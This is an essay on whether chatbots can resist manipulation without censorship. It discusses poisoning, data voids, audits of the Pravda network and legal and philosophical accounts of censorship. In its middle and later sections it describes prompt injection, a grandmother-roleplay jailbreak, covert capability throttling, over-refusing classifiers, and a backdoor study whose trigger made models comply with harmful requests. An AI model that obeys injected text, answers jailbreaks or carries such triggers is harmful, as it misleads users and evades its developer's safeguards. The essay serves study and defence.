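# Can AI systems resist manipulation without censorship or loss of openness?

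## What is manipulation of an AI system, and what is censorship?

Manipulation of an AI system is a deliberate attempt to change what the system says or does through covert or deceptive input, against the interests of its users. Censorship, in its undisputed sense, is a government's suppression of speech, but people have long disagreed about whether the word also covers what private companies do. Both issues arise in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from the public web and search it while they answer. Anyone can publish there, including propagandists and advertisers. To defend against manipulation, developers block some web pages, keep the workings of their systems private, and train chatbots to decline some questions. These defences can also shut out legitimate questions, legitimate sources and outside researchers.

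### How a chatbot comes to an answer

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Developers begin by collecting that text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, lists the usual sources: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The crawler that collects the web pages skips those behind a password and those whose owners have opted out. Anthropic then removes duplicates and filters the rest. So people have already made choices about what goes into the model's training data before anyone asks it a question.

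After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then have paid workers compare candidate answers, and train the model towards the ones the workers prefer. Anthropic also trains its models towards a written statement of values that it calls a constitution. Much of a chatbot's tendency to decline certain requests comes from this later training.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and users often never see. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes one for Claude Opus 5 on his weblog. It instructs the model to confirm the facts, give a fair account and offer no personal opinion when asked about recent export controls. A few such lines can change behaviour without retraining. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Fable 5.1's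 underlying model handled harmful requests.

Then the user types a prompt, and the system may perform retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use in its answer. All of this reaches the model as text, and the pieces can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks instructions from itself, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Some rules are fixed, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb, but others are defaults that a user can override, for example by asking for a rude roast. A fetched web page should have no authority, and the model should treat it only as material to read.

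Many developers add classifiers, which are separate models that label the main model's inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. Classifiers block some harmless content and allow some harmful content. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless requests about cybersecurity because the company wanted a wide margin of safety.

### Where outsiders can interfere

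The slowest way to manipulate a model is through its training data. Someone who publishes enough text can hope that a crawler picks it up and that the next model repeats it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes this under data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. LLM grooming is a looser term for publishing large amounts of text so that models absorb it in training or find it in search. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, quotes the propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites. Dougan's remark is good evidence of intent but no evidence of success, which outsiders can hardly check while developers keep their training data private.

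Planting a web page for an AI system's search to find is much easier. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, describes doing it in 20 minutes. He put an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, cited the results of a contest in South Dakota. His prowess soon appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. The topic helped a great deal. Hardly anyone searches for it, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, so his page had almost no competition. A topic like this is called a data void, meaning that so little reliable text exists on it that unreliable text dominates the search results. One blog post would not have the same effect on a well-documented topic, such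 as the height of Mount Everest.

An attacker can also manipulate an AI through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the AI reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. SC Media reported an early demonstration in which researchers used this technique to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize. A manipulated chatbot gives a wrong answer, but an AI agent that can send e-mail or spend money might do more harm.

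Users can also manipulate a model through their own prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its developer's rules. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) gives a well-known example, in which the user asks the model to imagine it is a grandmother telling a story about how to make methamphetamine. Early chatbots often complied. Developers have since patched many such tricks, but people keep finding new ones.

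Jailbreaks fit the definition of manipulation a little awkwardly, because the user does the deceiving and the interests at risk are usually someone else's. They still belong to the subject because developers respond to them with stricter refusals and filters, which also affect chemistry students and crime novelists.

### Steering from the inside

A developer controls every stage and can change the answers without telling anyone. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the line because xAI let users read the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and that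 the company removed the line once people pointed it out. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that after a later unauthorised change made Grok talk about "white genocide", xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and tighten its reviews.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had arranged for the model to give weaker help to people building frontier language models. This case is odder because the company disclosed the practice itself, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Willison (2026) reproduces the original wording, which says the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work through methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)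 for Fable 5, the company did this because it feared speeding up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that furious researchers objected above all to the secrecy, since a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know. Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction but made it visible, so that the safeguard now passes such requests to an older model. An open restriction amounts to a partial refusal, and the user can go elsewhere, whereas a secret one comes very close to manipulation of the system by its own maker. The general notice in the system card does little to change this, because users still could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

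Governments can influence the same stages through the companies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) notes that China's rules for generative AI require systems to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Sadeghi writes that when the ratings company NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, all of them identified it as a Russian atrocity except the Chinese model DeepSeek, which repeated China's official position. One such answer cannot show where the steering happened, because training data, later training, a system prompt or a filter could have produced it.

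### Manipulation, open persuasion and honest error

Philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts. In one account, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. The standard objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but easy to notice. In another account, manipulation is trickery that gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. Nagging does not fit this account either, so some philosophers count pressure as a separate form of manipulation.

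Little of this difficulty applies to planted web pages, which work because whoever wrote them hid something or lied, not because they nagged the chatbot. Among philosophical accounts of manipulation, the closest to the definition used for AI systems is a test that the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980. Goodin asked whether an interference is deceptive and whether it runs against the presumed will of those subject to it. For a chatbot, those people are its users, who end up misled whether or not a program can itself be manipulated.

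Open persuasion passes this test. A foreign ministry that publishes its case under its own name is persuading, even if the case is bad and the ministry hopes chatbots will quote it, because readers can see who is talking and discount its claims accordingly. Publishing the same text on the website of an invented local newspaper is manipulation. Sadeghi names two such Russian fronts, the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Theorists dispute whether a manipulator must believe that the reasons offered are bad or whether the reasons must actually be bad, but a publisher who believes every word in a fake newspaper still deceives readers about its source.

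Selective use of true facts is harder to judge. A company that publishes only its favourable test results isn't lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that choosing among true facts can itself be manipulative. There is probably no sharp line between acceptable and manipulative selection, but hiding the selection, or who made it, brings it closer to manipulation.

Honest error differs from manipulation in that nobody intends to mislead. A blogger may misremember a date, for example, or a model may invent a citation without anyone encouraging it to. Error may serve the user just as badly, and the user often can't tell from the answer alone which one happened. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because manipulators, unlike mistakes, adapt to defences.

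### Who counts as a censor?

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, adopts a common definition of censorship as the suppression of content deemed objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive. This definition does not specify who does the suppressing, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

State censorship occurs when a government forbids an answer or orders companies to withhold it, and every company that obeys withholds the same thing. When a company declines a request for its own reasons, the user may be able to ask a competitor. Editorial selection differs from both because some of it is unavoidable. A newspaper has limited space, and a chatbot that searches the web can read only a tiny part of it before answering.

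American law encourages people to use the word "censorship" only for what governments do. FIRE's *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina* notes that the First Amendment forbids government censorship but generally leaves private institutions free to restrict speech. An article in Tech Policy Press uses the same distinction to defend content moderation. A contributor to Econlib recalls making the point to a fellow panelist who had complained of censorship by social media companies. He said that Hillsdale College had not invited a Marxist to the panel, and that nobody would call this censorship because the college was using its own property as it wished. He did grant that the companies had behaved badly.

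In *Private Censorship*, the philosopher J.P. Messina takes the wider view that private parties can censor too. His examples include an editor at the *New York Times* who allegedly killed a column about a colleague's troubles. According to the Washington Examiner's review, *Does it take a government to censor?*, Messina's definition covers content that editors suppress because it would hurt their material interests. The reviewer complains that this groups worrying decisions with unworrying ones. Pluralistic's *Yes, It's Censorship* argues against the narrow view that only governments can censor, since it would make a place with no publicly owned spaces free of censorship by definition, however few companies control what people may say there. That objection seems right as far as it goes. A refusal by one chatbot among twenty is a nuisance, but it starts to resemble a ban if the other nineteen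 refuse too.

Researchers who test language models mostly use the word "censorship" broadly. Noels and colleagues call an explicit refusal to discuss a political topic hard censorship and the silent omission of notable facts soft censorship, and they concede that intention is often impossible to establish. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) try to count only refusals that stem from political sensitivity. To find them, they reduce a provocative prompt to its topics and test whether the model can answer questions about those topics. A model that still refuses is unlikely to be protecting anyone from a harmful request. The test is sensible, but it cannot distinguish refusals that result from a government's order from those that result from a company's wish to stay out of politics.

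It also misses answers that read fluently but leave out facts. Noels and colleagues look for these omissions by comparing models. If enough models mention a fact about a politician and one does not, they count an omission. Their method would miss a fact that every model leaves out.

### Three kinds of openness

Openness of answers is about which questions an AI system will answer. OpenAI calls the ideal "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions. Refusal is the defence that threatens this freedom. The harm it causes is over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests. For a filter, this harm is measured by the false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

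Openness of sources concerns which material the AI may draw on, and here the threat comes from lists of approved or blocked sites. A good list keeps out the Flagstaff Post. A careless one also keeps out a dissident's blog, or a small-town paper that no rater ever looked at. (Sadeghi's employer, NewsGuard, sells data that AI companies can use to exclude sites, and so has a commercial interest in this remedy.)

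The system's openness depends on whether its rules, data and weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Keeping the weights closed lets a company put filters around its model that users cannot remove, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the model for themselves. A developer can be open about some things and not others. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic published 319 pages about Fable 5 and its sister model but did not disclose their size, architecture, training data or methods.

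A defence against manipulation can reduce several kinds of openness or none. A secret blocklist restricts access to sources and also hides part of the system, while publishing a system prompt may help users catch manipulation without closing off anything. The trade-off also depends on whom the defence stops. A filter that blocks one student for every ten attackers gives up much less openness for the protection it provides than one that blocks ten students for every attacker. An assessment of any defence should therefore identify which kinds of openness it reduces, and by how much.

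## Is protecting an AI from manipulation a form of censorship?

Whether a defence against manipulation counts as censorship depends mostly on what triggers it. A developer is hardly a censor for discounting a website because it lies about who runs it, but comes much closer when dropping a site because of its opinions. Many defences fall somewhere in between. The main arguments about them predate chatbots and come from people writing about the printing press, the courts or social media.

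### Mill and the assumption of infallibility

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against silencing an opinion in *On Liberty* (1859). If the opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from arguing against it. Nobody can be sure which applies, so Mill concluded that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He denied that either governments or the public had a right to coerce opinion. Private companies are therefore not exempt from the argument, although a chatbot that leaves out a web page doesn't coerce anyone.

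Mill anticipated the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they should also be allowed to suppress opinions they honestly believe to be dangerous. He answered that people may act on a belief when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. Suppressing the opposing view removes that chance, and with it the reason for confidence in the belief. A chatbot that calls a claim false, and explains what its supporters say and where they go wrong, is acting on a belief, but one that responds as if the claim does not exist is preventing users from refuting that belief.

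Mill also rejected the argument that opinions may be suppressed for being harmful, even if not for being false. People dispute whether an opinion is harmful just as they dispute whether it is true, so the censor would have to be infallible about harm. A developer's policy on "harmful content" has the same problem.

The weak point in Mill's argument is his confidence that truth will win in open debate. In *Facts and the First Amendment*, Schauer objects that falsehoods such as Holocaust denial and astrology thrive even where speech is free. He adds that the people who built the free speech tradition, from Milton onwards, were not concerned with factual falsehood. Schauer does not conclude that governments should regulate it. But if truth does not reliably win, Mill's argument gives less reason to leave a chatbot unprotected from manipulation.

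Mill's text also leaves some room for defences against manipulation. He thought that suppressing facts and misstating the other side's case were among the gravest offences in debate, but he opposed punishing them by law because people so often commit them in good faith. That reason does not cover inventing a local newspaper, which nobody does in good faith. Mill also accepted that an opinion can lose its protection. A newspaper may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment. The opinion is the same in both cases, so Mill's objection must be to how the speaker uses it.

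### The right to seek and receive information

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. For chatbots, the right to receive information matters most. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes a Polish minister who said that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not AI. Even if he is right, people who use chatbots still have the right to receive information.

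The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) interprets the article broadly. The right covers deeply offensive expression, and the Covenant does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions or wrong interpretations of past events. The words "regardless of frontiers" also suggest that a government cannot justify blocking a source merely because it is foreign.

However, Article 19 does not entitle anyone to have a particular company fetch a particular page. It also allows states to restrict expression under certain conditions, for example to protect other people's rights. And a user who looks for news from Flagstaff and gets a Russian front site has not received the information they sought. The Committee wants states to protect people from private acts that impair these freedoms, as far as the rights can apply between private parties. Burying real newspapers under fake ones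 is arguably such an act, but the Committee was not writing about that, and deriving a duty to filter from its statement would be a stretch.

### When a few companies answer for everyone

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, told Index on Censorship that heavy restrictions on chatbots would reduce the diversity of perspectives people can get. This worry is stronger for chatbots than for search engines, because a dissatisfied search user can scroll down the list of results, while a chatbot typically gives one answer and the user may not be able to tell which pages it left out. The UN Human Rights Committee has a similar concern about the press, and asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they reduce the diversity of sources and views.

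But concentration also makes manipulation more rewarding. A propagandist who once had to fool a hundred editors may now need to manipulate only three or four chatbots. If those chatbots have no defences, the people who publish the most text gain influence over what users are told. Concentration is therefore a better reason to want more developers, with different defences, than to want no defences.

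### How a rule against falsehood can widen

Critics of "disinformation" rules fear that these rules spread from clear cases to doubtful ones, and Facebook's policy on the origin of COVID-19 is an example. In February 2021, the company said it would remove posts claiming that the virus was man-made. FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* quotes the company as saying that leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization, had "debunked" the claim. At that time, Facebook also banned claims that vaccines are toxic or do not work (Associated Press, 2021).

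In late May, Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, citing ongoing investigations and, once again, the advice of public health experts. Questions about the virus's origin had become more pronounced during the previous week, according to *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021).

The reversal shows that Facebook had treated an open question as closed for about three months, on the advice of respectable authorities, though it does not show that the claim was true. The list also combined two different kinds of claim. Someone who believes that vaccines are toxic may refuse one and fall ill. A belief about where the virus came from has no such direct effect, so the reason for removing the first claim hardly applies to the second.

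The wording also caused trouble, because "man-made" does not mean the same as "from a laboratory". A natural virus could escape from a laboratory studying it. Journalists confused the two. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021), for instance, describes the policy as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus emerged from a laboratory. A moderator or classifier working through thousands of posts could easily make the same mistake.

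AI developers could repeat this mistake and find it harder to undo. Facebook only had to change a rule, but a developer that had trained its models to reject the claim might have to retrain them, and could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Governments may also widen rules. Index on Censorship reports growing unease that public authorities could abuse vaguely worded AI laws, since authoritarian governments already use public safety to justify shutting down the internet.

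One reversal does not establish a tendency, though. The vaccine claims that Facebook banned were still false after the reversal. Facebook also corrected itself fairly quickly, and people could criticise the rule because the company had announced it. The case supports narrow, public rules that a company can easily undo, but it is a much weaker argument against having any rules.

### Censorship by flooding

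The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that a government can censor by adding material as well as by keeping it out. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), which set out the framework of her later book *Censored*, divides China's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for speech, and mostly affects journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, as China's Great Firewall does by blocking foreign websites. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people miss the rest.

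Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax because they work by requiring extra effort that most people won't make. In surveys, only about 3–5% of urban residents in China reported using a VPN, the software that gets around the firewall. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government workers flood social media with about 448 million comments a year under false names. Most of these comments cheer for China or change the subject instead of arguing with critics, so a filter for false statements would find little to remove.

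If flooding is a form of censorship, a chatbot with no defense against it passes the censorship on to users. Because the model reads the sources, users may not notice that the same text came up fifty times. Some models already repeat a government's position, as DeepSeek did on Bucha. On this view, a developer that gives the repeated text less weight is resisting censorship.

However, Roberts's categories also apply to defences. She counts content filtering and keyword blocking as friction, and in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020) she includes the reordering of search results among the Chinese government's tools. A chatbot that silently drops a page creates the same sort of friction for anyone who wanted it. Chinese companies filter at the direction of a government that wants to hide what reflects badly on it. That is an important difference, but users can't see from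 outside why a filter blocks something.

Roberts's evidence suggests that filters are less dangerous when users are told about them. Only half of the internet users in her survey of Chinese cities knew that the firewall existed, and she thinks many people who run into censorship mistake it for a computer problem. People who recognise censorship often get angry, and some find a way around it. After China suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, Roberts and a co-author found signs of what they believe were millions of VPN downloads. A disclosed filter is therefore a poor tool for censorship, but it can still serve users who want protection.

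In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, the legal scholar Tim Wu writes that American courts developed free speech law on the assumptions that speakers were few, that listeners had time for them, and that the government was the main threat. Now almost anyone can publish and attention is scarce, so drowning out a speaker can work as well as arresting one. The US government used both methods during the First World War, prosecuting opponents of the war and running a propaganda agency with more than 150,000 employees. Judges eventually restrained the prosecutions but never examined the propaganda, which Wu thinks probably influenced wartime speech more.

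Courts still say little about flooding, because they treat it as either private conduct or the government's own protected speech. In 2017, someone used bots and the names of over 100,000 real people to send an American regulator comments opposing its net neutrality rules. Anyone could still comment, but the flood made the consultation a much less useful guide to public opinion.

Geoffrey Stone, another legal scholar, disagrees with Wu in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that these newer threats stand out only because the First Amendment has worked so well against the older one, government censorship. If he is right, lawmakers who weakened that protection to fight flooding might bring censorship back. This risk is a good reason to keep governments from judging content, but it gives a company little reason to leave its own chatbot undefended. However, a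 law requiring particular defences would meet constitutional objections in the United States.

### Whose judgement does a filter protect?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation bypasses a person's own judgement. The paper adopts the hidden-influence account and adds that such influence exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, so that the person acts for reasons they cannot see. It considers manipulation harmful even when the result is good, because it harms the process of deciding, but accepts that a greater benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh this harm.

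Susser and co-authors were thinking mainly of personalised advertising, which exploits the weaknesses of individual people. A web page planted to deceive a model exploits the model's weaknesses instead. It still fits their account, because they treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and the user ends up relying on a belief that someone planted. So a developer that blocks such pages can claim to protect its users' judgement without replacing it. But the defence has to be open, because a model that secretly steered people towards true beliefs would do them the harm that Susser and co-authors describe.

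Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that manipulation need not undermine a person's autonomy. They imagine a woman called Cordula, whose self-improvement app prompts her to question her habits. She stops seeing several old friends, starts preparing for a triathlon and endorses all of this on reflection. She is autonomous by the usual tests, yet the app seems to have manipulated her.

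The example isn't entirely convincing. The app seems to hide nothing from Cordula, so anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could deny that it manipulates her. Klenk and Hancock argue more convincingly that only empirical work can show whether online technology reduces people's autonomy. A developer that blocks a site to protect its users' judgement should have some evidence that such sites sway people.

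The philosopher Alvin Goldman went further in his 1991 paper "Epistemic Paternalism" and defended withholding evidence from people to help them reach the truth. His central example is a judge who keeps hearsay, or a defendant's past crimes, from a jury. People should normally have all the relevant evidence, but jurors may give such evidence too much weight and judge more accurately without it. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, describes Goldman's idea as a form of protection in which one party is more reliable than the other. If a court may withhold evidence for this reason, perhaps a chatbot may withhold a page that would probably mislead its reader.

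Filtering a chatbot's sources is harder to justify than excluding evidence from a trial. A judge knows which question the jury has to answer, but a developer usually doesn't know why a user is asking, and a page that is worthless for one purpose may be the best evidence for another. For example, an article claiming that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha is useless as a guide to what happened there, but a student of Russian propaganda needs it. Courts also exclude evidence under known rules, after hearing lawyers from both sides, and a higher court can overrule the judge, whereas a publisher may never find out that its page has disappeared from a chatbot's answers.

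Another argument for protection is that every chatbot answer is filtered, because a chatbot has to select which information to use. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Index on Censorship that the problem with AI is the difficulty of finding unfiltered information, but switching off a defence against manipulation would not provide it. The choice of pages would then depend on the search ranking, which people can learn to exploit.

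Developers have to leave some material out, but that doesn't justify every choice they make. A librarian cannot buy every book, but would still deserve blame for buying only one party's books. Developers should likewise be judged by how they select. A fair rule would give the same result if the political sides were reversed, and would still let users get the omitted material by asking for it.

### Two ways to draw the line

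Human rights law has a three-part test for restrictions on speech, which the UN Human Rights Committee explains in detail.

- **Legality.** The restriction must have a basis in law. The law must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
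- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must work, it must be the least intrusive measure that would, and it must be in proportion to the interest it protects.

To justify a restriction, the state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. In the Committee's example, a state bans commercial advertising in one language to protect the speakers of another. The ban fails the test if the state could have protected them without restricting expression.

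This test binds states. It applies to companies only through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out a responsibility to respect human rights but are not legally binding. A company also cannot literally satisfy the first part of the test, because it does not make laws. The closest it can come is to publish a rule so that website owners know what will get their pages excluded.

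A second tool comes from Camille François, who studied online influence campaigns at the research company Graphika. Her 2019 paper *Actors, Behaviors, Content* separates three things people tend to call "disinformation". Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns. Deceptive behaviour makes a few people look like many, for example through many fake accounts. Harmful content is harmful because of the messages themselves. She finds that governments have concentrated on content, probably because everyone can see it, although human rights law protects much of what they consider harmful. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the working group that released her paper advised policy makers to focus on actors and behaviour instead.

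Facebook used this distinction in March 2019, when it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. It said it was acting on behaviour, not content, because the people involved had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. Later analysis found that the network had also spread hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook did not have to rule on any of that material.

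Outsiders find the approach hard to check because only the platform can see most of the evidence of coordination, whereas anyone can read a post and judge whether it deserved removal. François also warns that people acting in good faith can get caught by mistake, and she asks whether platforms will notify them and let them appeal.

### A network of 150 copied news sites

Suppose a foreign company secretly runs 150 websites that pose as the local newspapers of 150 towns. The sites all print the same articles under the names of invented reporters. Some articles claim that a well-documented massacre was staged. Others argue that sanctions against the company's home country have failed. Others report real cases of corruption, but only in one political party.

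A developer can act against this network without considering its opinions. The mildest step is to count the 150 copies as one source, so that the model does not treat repetition as confirmation. Genuine local papers also print identical articles, which they buy from news agencies, but they lose very little if a chatbot counts an agency report once. Blocking every site that carries copied text would shut those papers out. The network is deceptive because it invents reporters and hides its owner. Whatever a network's politics, that deception justifies stronger steps, such as labelling its sites or leaving them out of ordinary searches.

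The chatbot needs to take more care when acting on who runs the network. It can name the owner if it has good evidence, but that evidence may arrive late. François recalls a 2014 hoax about a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon saw through it, but technology companies and the US government took a few more years to confirm that a Russian troll farm was responsible. Foreign or state ownership alone is also a poor reason to exclude a source. When Twitter stopped accepting advertisements from state-controlled media in 2019, François expected it to have trouble telling those outlets apart from independent public broadcasters.

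The articles about sanctions express a viewpoint, and neither of these grounds justifies suppressing it. If the company published them under its own name, a chatbot should be able to find them and say whose opinion they express. The massacre claim, however, concerns a matter of fact, so a chatbot asked about the massacre has to judge it. The chatbot should say that the claim is false and explain how investigators know, but it doesn't need to hide that people make the claim.

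A government order requiring every chatbot to block the 150 sites would be harder to justify. A law against impersonating newspapers might be precise enough, but one against "disinformation" probably would not. Protecting elections might count as a legitimate aim, since the UN Human Rights Committee accepts restrictions that protect the right to vote, although its concern there is intimidation and coercion rather than deception. The order would most likely fail on necessity, because the Committee considers generic bans on whole sites incompatible with Article 19 and holds that restrictions should generally target specific content. Requiring disclosure of who owns the sites would also be less intrusive.

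Some of the network's influence would survive all of these measures. A blogger might read the massacre article, believe it and repeat it under her own name. She has hidden nothing and coordinated with nobody, so a developer could exclude her only because of what she says. The one-sided corruption reports are even harder to deal with once an honest newspaper repeats them, because they are all true, though a chatbot can still look for what they leave out.

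## How often do planted falsehoods reach chatbot answers, and does refusing help?

Chatbots seldom repeat planted falsehoods when answering ordinary questions, but they do so more often when asked about an obscure planted story. Auditors' figures range from about 5% to 33%, largely because the auditors asked different questions. Refusing to answer keeps some falsehoods from users, but it also withholds almost as many correct answers.

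Much of the testing concerns the Pravda network, a real group of copied news sites that spreads pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts its output for 2024 at 3.6 million articles. According to Sadeghi, the network only republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and others believe it publishes more for machines than for people, which would make it the largest known attempt at LLM grooming.

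### Training and retrieval

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. Text absorbed in training stays with the model and leaves no trace visible to users. A retrieved page often appears as a link in the answer, and its effect ends when the search stops returning it.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network's sites on Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training data, and Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, but outsiders usually can't tell whether other companies did the same.

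In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker needs surprisingly few documents to plant a backdoor in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

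A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

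Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other triggers. In one experiment the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in another it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so adding clean text doesn't affect what the model learns about it. A false claim about the massacre in Bucha, however, has to compete with many accurate reports on the same subject. For a belief, the proportion of false to true text probably matters, not just the number of false documents. The fact that 250 documents can plant a trigger therefore doesn't show that the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles have succeeded in planting false beliefs.

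The attackers' aims also differ, since a backdoor is meant to stay hidden until someone uses the trigger, while a propagandist wants the false claim to appear in answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data, not writing enough of them.

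Invented names fall somewhere between a trigger and a belief. An attacker can create a data void by making up a person nobody has written about. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. According to Sadeghi, the only Jepp Hansen previously mentioned online was an obscure 19th-century Danish immigrant to America. The false story therefore had almost no competition, and several chatbots repeated it.

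### Two audits of the same network

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They tested 15 false stories, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Some answers cited Pravda directly. For example, the French company Mistral's chatbot used a Pravda article to support a false claim that a Ukrainian interpreter had fled to Bulgaria.

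*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result about six weeks later. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

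Five of the questions were from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. Three were about familiar claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The questions about familiar claims led to no Pravda citations, the NewsGuard questions led to 14, and the questions about details found only in Pravda stories led to 20.

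Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have turned up in answers to all sorts of questions. Instead, it turned up where there was little or no reliable coverage, so the chatbot used whatever it could find.

This is fairly good evidence that the network had not changed what models say about well-covered subjects, though it rests on only three questions. It is weaker evidence against manipulation in general. A network that copies everything from Russian state media will fill many data voids without targeting any of them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, which Pravda doesn't do. Even if they are right about its strategy, a planted story that reaches a user through a void still misleads that user. Data voids explain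 where manipulation works, so they are not really an alternative explanation to it.

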